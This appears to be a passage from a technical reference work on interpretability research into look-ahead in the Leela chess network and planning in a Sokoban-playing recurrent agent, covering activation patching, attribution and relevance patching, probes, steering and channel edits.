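The altered board for this puzzle differs from the original only on h6, which is on the same file as h4. Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, h6 has the largest effect because of this difference. In the middle layers the largest effect is at h4, and in late layers it is at g6, where the policy head reads off the knight's move.

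They measured effects as changes in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Across all the puzzles, patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

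The patched values come from a board on which the right move no longer works, so this experiment tests necessity. It supports the claim that the network needs information stored on the third move's landing square. Patching the second move's landing square had no similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The opponent's best reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or suppressing it may not make the first move look worse.

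### Heads that connect the moves

Information on h4 can affect the knight's move only if it reaches the squares the policy head reads for that move. Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of the 360 attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. It often moves information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. In 29.8% of puzzles, this connection was the strongest of the head's 4,096 connections between squares.

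They then set that single connection to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. The connection was less important in most puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect than removing this one. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, so removing only one is a very precise intervention.

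Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move. From attention patterns, they found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece would do after it has moved. In the example, the rook heads would carry the effects of a rook on h4 to the squares it attacks.

To test this, they took puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. They blocked what these heads read from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move, and left the connection to the piece's starting square intact. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect.

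Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move. Its form copies the way an attention head compares two positions:

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c

Here t₁ is the first move's landing square, y is a candidate for the third move's landing square, h is the activations on a square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. On puzzles held back from training, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The selection of puzzles helps explain the high accuracy, because there would be no single third move to predict if the opponent had several good replies or Leela had misjudged the position.

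### How general is the result?

All these results come from hard puzzles that Leela solves, so they do not show how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%. In those puzzles, removing L12H12's 4,095 other connections did more damage than removing the one that seemed special.

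A second problem is what counts as look-ahead. A network that stored a pattern such as "give up the knight on g6, then mate with the rook on h4" as a single unit would still need to represent h4, so patching h4 would still spoil its answer. The piece-movement heads make this less likely because they suggest that the network works out consequences from how pieces move, but they could also be part of a large collection of stored patterns. Jenner and colleagues do not describe the network's algorithm, and they tested only one line of play per puzzle.

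*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. A puzzle of type 112 has its first two moves on one square and its third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In type 123, all three squares differ. L12H12 was most important in type 112, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73. No single head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123. L12H12 also had a larger effect when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17 had a larger effect in longer puzzles without checkmate.

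The fifth move's landing square also affected the first move, again depending on the pattern. The effect was strong in type 11223, where the opponent answers each of the solver's first two moves with a capture, but almost absent in type 11233, where the solver's last move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found the same order for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. He concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances.

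The seventh move, the solver's fourth, seems to be near the limit of what the experiments could detect. In the puzzles Cruz shows, the probe for the move's landing square did only slightly better than a probe on a random network, and patching had a small effect.

To study how Leela handles alternative lines, Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Only 609 met all the conditions. When Cruz patched activations at the square where one line's third move lands, the odds of the other line's first move often rose. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines.

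The network seems to store future squares for both lines. It is less certain that it compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. If two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that weakens one strengthens the other, even if the network evaluates each line separately. The groups were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles behind each result for an individual pattern. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela, using sparse replacement layers, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Cruz accepts that the patching experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and suggests testing it on chess with slightly different rules.

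### Solutions that the network discards

Keeping only solved puzzles also removed every case in which Leela might have found the right move internally and then played something else. Sandmann and colleagues looked for these cases with the logit lens, a method for reading a network's provisional answer at each layer. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the normalisation steps, and passed the result to the policy head.

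In a tournament between the provisional policies, the policy read from the input alone had a rating of 351, the one after layer 10 had 1,082, and the full network had 2,268. In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked a different move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. With filters matching those of the first study, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so about 27% of the total were forgotten.

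One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions and earlier layers get the right move by luck. This is plausible because 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and a layer that generally favors aggressive moves would get some of them right. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, measuring the log odds of the right move, which still had some probability even though Leela did not play it.

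The forgotten puzzles showed the same pattern as the solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square was unusually important in the middle and late layers. Removing the key connection in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also tested the forgotten puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the right move first at the second-to-last layer. Removing the same connection cost the right move its first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, the right move stayed first, so other routes or simpler preferences must also have supported it.

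In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have overturned it. The network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Yet its value head rated the position after the right move higher in 97.0% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. They scored moves with hand-written measures from an older chess engine, such as the safety of each king, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. They used a steering vector at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously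 failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random vectors did not have this effect.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety can change which move the network chooses, but weaker evidence that steering simply recovers an answer the network had already computed. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier answer to recover. Puzzles are designed to reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggression will help even when look-ahead has found nothing. The gain also does not imply stronger play over whole games.

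The training target does not explain the failure either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. The policy head would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. The network's preference for safe moves probably works well in the positions it was trained on. The full engine also finds the solutions with enough search, but it needs more search than it would if it started from the second-to-last layer's policy.

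These findings change how to read the first study. Jenner and colleagues showed that damaging look-ahead can make Leela miss the right move, but only in puzzles where the network otherwise played it. In the forgotten puzzles, the same mechanism supports the winning move, but other influences override it. Look-ahead is therefore one contribution to a move's score, and later layers can outweigh it. One cannot predict Leela's move just from knowing that the mechanism exists, or even that it has found the solution.

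### The cost of patching, and two shortcuts

Patching every square at every layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 runs per position, plus one run on each of the two boards, or about 21.6 million runs for 22,500 puzzles. Leela is small enough for this, and all the experiments in the first study took about a day on a fast graphics processor. Patching each activation separately would be impractical. It would take 737,280 runs per position, because each square has 768 activations at each layer.

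Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It runs the network once on each input and then computes gradients, as some saliency methods do, but for activations inside the network. The estimate for one site is

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇m

where a is the site's activations in the run being explained, a′ is its activations in the other run, and ∇m is the gradient of the measured output with respect to a. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many sites there are.

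Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose a layer divides a number by its absolute value, so that 2 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. Patching 2 to −2 changes the result by −2. But the gradient at 2 is zero, because 2.1 also becomes 1, so attribution patching estimates no effect. The normalisation steps in a transformer do something similar to a whole list of numbers.

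*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with real patching in a small language model. The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better overall than a much slower search based on real patching. Rough estimates may therefore be good enough for choosing what to test next.

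Two studies from 2026 try to correct the errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from the curvature of the output, which one additional calculation can estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) adds a few real patches, which can work because the errors are often concentrated in a small number of components. In one test on the language model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

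Relevance patching, or RelP, takes another approach and joins two of the methods in this reference work. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ρ

In ordinary relevance propagation, a site's relevance is its activation times a coefficient ρ, which depends on the propagation rules. RelP instead multiplies ρ by the change in activation. The rule for normalisation treats the divisor as a constant. In the example above, the divisor stays at 2, so ρ is ½ and RelP correctly estimates −4 × ½ = −2. For a patch from 2 to 4, however, RelP would estimate +1 although the result stays the same.

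Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both shortcuts on 100 pairs of prompts in which a language model has to work out who received something. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and real patching for some of the models.

| Model | Patched site | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | Residual stream | 0.740 | 0.853 |
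| GPT-2 Large | Feed-forward outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | Residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B | Feed-forward outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better almost everywhere, by the most for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. Its correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even though a shortcut is most useful on large models. In a second test, RelP found circuits of sparse autoencoder features about as well as integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps and needed more compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports good results for RelP on a benchmark for finding circuits.

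No published study appears to have used RelP on a policy, and the nearest work is on robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared ordinary attribution patching with activation patching on two robot policies that follow written instructions. The estimates were close for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so accuracy on one policy does not guarantee accuracy on another. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) tracks the relevance of camera images, words and joint readings through a robot's episode, but does not compare two runs.

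Leela would be a good test for RelP because it is feasible to run the 960 real patches and compare the results. The network is about the size of GPT-2 Small, where RelP did well, but RelP would need some new rules to handle Leela's architecture. Leela's policy head multiplies the activations of two squares, and an extra component adjusts the attention weights using the whole board. A common rule for attention treats those weights as fixed, which would hide any effect a patch has on where the heads attend. That effect may be part of how Leela finds the rook move. The altered boards also lower the probability of the right move from above 50% to below 10%, and any method that extrapolates from a single point may be less accurate over such a large change.

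### What patching one site at a time can miss

Even exact patching gives incomplete information when two sites interact. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* analyses the case where site A feeds site B. Patching A makes B recompute, while patching B leaves A at its original value, so neither experiment sets both sites independently.

For example, suppose B normally copies A and both are 0 in the original run. One hypothesis is that the output is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a). Patching A to 2 makes B equal to 2, and both hypotheses predict 4. Patching B to 3 leaves A at 0, and both predict 3. Only patching both A and B can separate the hypotheses. With A set to 2 and B set to 3, the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 7.

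*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates how much single-site patching can miss in this way if the output is a polynomial of degree three or less and the sites have simple linear connections. It misses 3 of the 10 independent terms (30%) with two sites, and 40 of 56 (71.4%) with five. Real networks are less extreme. In all 185 runs on three language models, single-site patching could in principle detect the interaction, but in 171 of them, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites changed together.

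The proposed remedy takes four readings of the output Y:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

"Only A changed" means the researcher holds B at its original value instead of recomputing it. If T is zero, B's effect is the same whatever happens to A. In the example, the first hypothesis gives T = 0 and the second gives T = 6.

The test does not always find a large interaction. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, one group of heads steers attention away from a repeated name and another copies the remaining name into the answer. When researchers fixed the copying head's output, changing an earlier head altered the copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The change could be larger for individual combinations. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, though a comparison with unrelated heads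 was inconclusive. Because the researchers fixed the copying head's output, the test does not measure how the earlier head influences that output.

The finding about Leela's third move requires only that patching h4 lower the odds of the knight move, whatever else happens in the network. How h4 and g6 interact matters for the larger account, in which information goes from h4 through L12H12 to g6 and decides the move there. When Jenner and colleagues patched h4, the network recomputed g6, but when they patched g6, h4 kept its original value. The two effects may therefore overlap, and they do not show what g6 would contribute if h4 had changed. Removing the connection in L12H12 comes closer to testing the link, but it had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles.

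A more direct test would patch h4 at layer 10 while holding g6 at its original values in the layers after L12H12. If the effect of h4 disappeared, all of it would pass through g6, and any effect that remained would take another route. The link runs through attention, which never completely hides a polynomial interaction in the idealised cases analysed in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Single-site patching on Leela is therefore more likely to give weak evidence about an interaction than no evidence.

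The four readings would also help with the two lines of play that Cruz studied. A researcher could patch the third move's landing square in each line, separately and together, and measure the difference between the raw scores of the two first moves. Using the raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities, avoids interactions that arise only because probabilities must add up to 1. If the importance of one line's square then depended on the state of the other's, that would be better evidence that the network compares the lines. Testing a pair of sites takes only a few extra runs, but the 960 sites form 460,320 pairs in every position, so a researcher would need a specific hypothesis or a shortcut such as RelP to choose which pairs to test.

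## Planning inside a Sokoban-playing recurrent network

Leela picks its move in a single pass through its layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. But a recurrent agent can carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next and keep working on it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

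### The game and the agent

In this version of Sokoban, the agent walks around an 8 by 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it cannot pull a box or push two at once, so it cannot undo some pushes. If a box is in a corner that is not a target, the agent can never get behind it to push it out, and the level is lost.

A push that makes a level unsolvable can also look like progress. For example, one box may stand beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a reward of 1 but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never earn the reward of 10 for finishing the level.

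The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its stored values it keeps, overwrites and outputs. A ConvLSTM arranges these values in channels and updates the values at each square from the 3 by 3 block around it. The agent has three such layers, and each layer's cell state consists of 32 numbers per square of the board.

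Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Researchers call each run a tick. If i is the encoded board and s is everything the layers have stored, a tick computes

sₙ = f(i, sₙ₋₁)

with the same weights f every time. Each convolution moves information by one square, although a pooling step also spreads a summary of each layer over the whole board.

Bush and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method for 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. The training was model-free, meaning the agent had no simulator of the game and was not explicitly trained to predict the next board. By contrast, DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of its environment and explores it with a hand-written search algorithm.

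DRC agents nevertheless behave as if they plan. They solve more levels when they have to stand still for the first few moves, which gives them extra ticks before they act. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a gain of 4.7% in the solve rate when the network receives the first observation ten times. But extra time could also help a network that applies learned rules of thumb instead of planning.

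### What would count as a plan

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets them influence its actions. Unlike most definitions of planning in reinforcement learning, theirs does not require an explicit model of the environment, a requirement that would exclude the DRC.

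They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- the direction in which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

In both cases, the answer can also be "never". The right answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

The smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers stored for one square and had 160 weights. Because the answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be very accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which scores the probe on each of the five answers separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the results. The table gives the averages of the probes' scores for the individual answers.

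| Probe's view | Prediction | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | Agent's step | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| One square | Box push | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 3 by 3 squares | Agent's step | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 by 3 squares | Box push | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The raw board is an easy baseline to beat because a single square has only seven possible contents, while the network's numbers for that square already reflect its surroundings. An untrained network of the same design, like the one Jenner and colleagues used for chess, would have been a harder test. Comparing scores with and without the neighbouring squares is more informative. Including them doubles the score on the raw board but adds little on the network's cell state, so the network stores most of this information at the square it concerns.

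The same method also ruled out the idea that the agent stores a timed list of actions, such as "left, left, up". If it did, a probe should be able to read the action for a given number of steps ahead, but probes that took a whole layer as input predicted these actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board did.

### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues watched plans form by drawing the probes' predictions as arrows on the board after each tick or move. In many examples, one line of arrows grew forward from a box while another grew backward from a target, until the two met. Several routes could grow during the same tick. The researchers call this parallelized bidirectional search. Searching from both ends is often efficient, and it suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

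The arrows also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating its plans. In one level, they first led two boxes to the same target, then one box's route switched to a different target. In another level, they led a box into a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, then changed to a longer route.

The researchers chose these examples from levels they had built to make plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often such changes occur. In 1,000 episodes, they also held the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks.

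The corridor trap is a sharper test. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of several corridor lengths. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. To do the same, it had to stand still for two moves at length 10 and three at length 14. In the plans Bush and colleagues drew for the longest corridors, the agent's path grew back from the far end, and the fatal push disappeared once the path reached the corridor's mouth.

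A search that works back from the far box at a limited speed would produce this pattern. The timing alone is weaker evidence of such a search, because a simple warning signal spreading from square to square would also take longer in a longer corridor.

Some examples fit the account less well. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan only sometimes changed. On boards without an agent, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, but on some of these boards the finished plan later vanished, which the researchers cannot explain.

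### Writing a different plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited the cell state while it played. A probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer. Adding one of these vectors to the numbers stored for a square should make the network represent that answer there:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the cell state on the square and w is the vector for, say, "down".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. At every move, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent or box had started along it. In this closed-loop test, an edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the whole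 level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and for the agent's path, the standard deviation of their success rate between sets of vectors was more than 30 percentage points. With only two routes available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. The box edits in layer 3 are the clearest result because random vectors almost never worked there.

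Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for edits to the agent's path than for edits to the box's path. The agent edits therefore worked largely by marking squares to avoid, so the box edits are better evidence that a researcher can write a new path into the network.

The vectors could also improve the agent's play. In 200 further levels with a corridor trap, the agent solved none without extra time and most of them with it. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels that it otherwise failed. General disruption does not easily explain this improvement. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the vector for stepping into the corridor was highly successful, but the vector for pushing the box was no better than random.

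The researchers probed 50 copies of the agent saved early in training, and the copies with better probe scores also gained more from extra time. This fits the planning account, but many abilities improve together early in training.

### Channels that hold the path

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC of the same size, trained for two billion moves, and found that they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state, the output each layer passes on after every tick. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high activations mark future moves. Twenty mark box moves, ten mark the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

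The other 37 channels include eight for the agent's next action and eight for objects, mostly targets. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50. This lets the network store two plans for one square. If one box has to be pushed rightward across a square and another later has to be pushed down from it, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the first push is over.

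Because the plan is stored in single channels, the researchers could look for the planning procedure in the convolution weights between them. Each set of weights, or kernel, determines how activations on a 3 by 3 block affect the square in the middle. Leaving out turns and the LSTM's gates, the update for a "right" channel along one row looks roughly like this:

rₓ′ = a·rₓ₋₁ + b·rₓ₊₁ + c·rₓ − k·dₓ + eₓ

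Here rₓ and dₓ are the activations for pushing right and down from square x. The other terms work as follows:

- The forward weight a extends a path. A box pushed right from square x − 1 arrives at x, so it can continue right from there.
- The backward weight b works out what has to come before. To push a box right from x + 1, the agent can first push it right from x.
- The weights c and k make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the other on the same square.
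- The term eₓ comes from the objects on the board. It starts paths at boxes and targets and is negative where a path has to stop.

The weights a and b encode part of the game's rules, namely where a box goes when the agent pushes it. Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels. Separate kernels handle turns. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

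The same weights also make the network backtrack. If a path runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the path and erases it, and another route can take its place.

### One small level

Taufeeque and colleagues traced a level where a box has two equally good routes to its target. A simplified version fits on nine squares, in columns A to C and rows 1 to 3, numbered from the top. The box is at A1 and the target is at C3. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

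1. The kernels that read the board activate "down" and "right" at A1, where the box is. They also activate the two possible last pushes, "right" at B3 and "down" at C2.
2. The forward kernels add "down" at A2 and "right" at B1. The backward kernels add "right" at A3 and "down" at C1.
3. The pieces now meet. A push down from A2 brings the box to A3, where "right" is already active, and the turn kernels strengthen this connection. The same happens on the other route at C1.
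4. The forward kernels would also continue the paths past the target, but negative input from the target cancels this.
5. "Down" and "right" compete at A1. Suppose they start at 0.6 and 0.5, with c = 1.5 and k = 0.8, and ignore the other terms. After one update they are 0.50 and 0.27, and after two they are 0.53 and almost zero.
6. With "right" gone from A1, the route through B1 and C1 loses its support and fades.

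In the real network, both routes were visible by the second tick of the first move. The competition between "down" and "right" on the box's square ended at the last tick of the second move, with "down" winning because it strengthened itself slightly more.

The network still has to turn the box's route into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so a kernel copies the "box down" path into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, and a small network converts the result into an action. After a push, the new observation cancels the completed part of the plan.

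### Tests of the circuit

If the path channels store the plan, the agent should play much worse without their memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what chosen channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute their values from the board and the other channels. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The path channels' larger effect is not only due to their greater number, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

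The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, using 10,000 moves from recorded play.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe vectors | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe vectors | 20.7% |

They conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent results support this more clearly than the box results, which differ by only 3.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty of more than two points on each figure. The 20.7% is compatible with the success rate of over 90% reported for agent vectors in earlier work. Bush and colleagues' edits in that work covered a whole route and continued through the level, while this test required a particular next action, often when the agent was pushing a box and the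 agent channels had little influence.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested single parts of the mechanism. When they removed the kernels that connect "down" and "right" in a level with two good routes, both routes stayed active. To test backtracking, they made the negative activations at obstacles positive. In one level, the plan then went through a wall. In cases from 512 levels, this edit kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative activations in short-term channels often come from competition between directions instead.

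The circuit doesn't measure path length, so the network should sometimes choose a longer path by mistake. Short paths usually win only because they connect first. The researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the starting state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

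The researchers also used the circuit to fix a failure on large boards. The network was trained on 10 by 10 boards, including a border of walls, and on much larger boards its activations faded before a path was complete. On a family of zigzag levels, the original network failed beyond 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40 by 40 board, however, the plan could get stuck in a loop.

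Four more networks trained from different random starts also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The main finding therefore does not depend on a single training run, which was a risk given how much the Minecraft agents differed.

### Probes, edits and weights

A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, and editing those activations tests whether the network uses it. The two methods can give different results within one agent. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move. Probes read box routes slightly better from its eighth layer than from its sixth, but edits to those routes worked much better in the sixth. The eighth layer may only contain a copy of a plan that the network settled on in an earlier layer.

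Reading the weights shows how the network computes the plan. The network applies the same kernels to every square of every board, so an account based on kernels also covers untested levels, whereas an edit's success rate describes only the levels in the test. But the account is incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues mostly ignored the cell state that each layer carries between moves. Replacing that state with its average lowered the solve rate by about 21%. When they tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 66% for box channels and about 50% for agent channels, so the labels describe only part of what the channels hold.

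Strict activation patching would copy the recurrent state from a run on one level into a run on another, but neither study's main tests did this. Bush and colleagues added probe vectors, and Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in values they had chosen. The memory ablation comes closest to patching because the network itself computes the replacement values, from a state in which the chosen channels hold no information from earlier steps.

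Strict patching would be a useful addition. A researcher could take two levels that differ by one wall, so that only the long route is open in one of them, and copy the path channels from that level into the other. The copied plan would be one that the network had formed itself, which is uncertain with added vectors. Bush and colleagues found that edits worked less well when the vectors were too large, probably because the activations then left their normal range.

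### One game and a chosen definition

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because each layer stores a grid the same shape as the board, and each push affects only neighbouring squares. A plan drawn as arrows on squares is therefore easy for the network to store and for people to find. Tasks without a grid, such as controlling a robot's joint angles, lack this advantage.

Bush and colleagues also found similar box and agent plans in a 24-block convolutional network without recurrence, where the plans became more accurate with each block rather than each tick. They reported preliminary probe results for a DRC in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

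Their conclusion also depends on concepts they chose in advance. Probes trained to detect arrows can't find plans represented in other ways, and a person who sees lines of arrows meet may too readily interpret this as search. The path channels reduce this concern, because Taufeeque and colleagues found the same directions in single channels and found weights that extend paths from both ends.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether teams of AI agents would reach the same findings. They gave the teams the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, but withheld the earlier results and web access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings from the original study, which Chung co-authored. The agents usually probed for concepts similar to those in the original study, but they had more trouble with causal edits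 and did not find that the network searches from both ends.

This is some evidence that the concepts were not chosen arbitrarily. The agents' language models may have been trained on the original paper, but recall alone would not explain why other AI research systems, some using the same models, recovered less than 20% of the findings.

Whether the mechanism counts as planning depends on how much evaluation the term requires. The circuit generates candidate routes, removes those that hit obstacles and selects among the rest, which meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

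The researchers' evidence is strongest for how the network finds a route for one box. They cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch between boxes, and much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. Small changes to an obstacle or to the agent's position also sometimes change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

### Memory in other recurrent agents

DreamerV3 is a recurrent agent that does learn an explicit model of its environment. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched for small sets of weights that are enough for the agent to store and use memories. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the weights kept full performance on the task, and edits based on them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. Applying the same selection of weights to undertrained versions of the agent improved them.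 Selecting weights can therefore add ability, so a circuit's good performance does not prove that the full agent relies on the same weights.

Other work on recurrent agents relies more on probes. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that probes can decode the position of simulated foraging agents up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from their recurrent state, and presents this as support for long-range planning. But an agent that follows regular habits would also have a predictable future position. Edits like those made in the Sokoban network could help distinguish planning from habit.

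*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes another way probes can mislead. It uses probes to check whether training for reward teaches recurrent agents to track a hidden state that changes by fixed rules. A linear probe on the agent's own play found a shortfall in 106 tasks, and a small nonlinear probe confirmed it in 103 of them. Probing on random play instead revealed shortfalls in ten more tasks. In those ten, the agent's own play had made the probes look better than they were because it visited some states much more often than others.

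## Sparse autoencoders on a chess network's planned moves

The Sokoban network stored its plan in single channels, so researchers could label the channels one by one. Most networks are harder to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A linear probe can still find information spread over many units, but only if someone thinks to look for it. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions from the activations without a list of concepts, and people then try to work out what each direction means.

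In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the chess engine Leela to find concepts that distinguish good plans from bad ones. The work used a convolutional network, whereas the patching experiments used a transformer.

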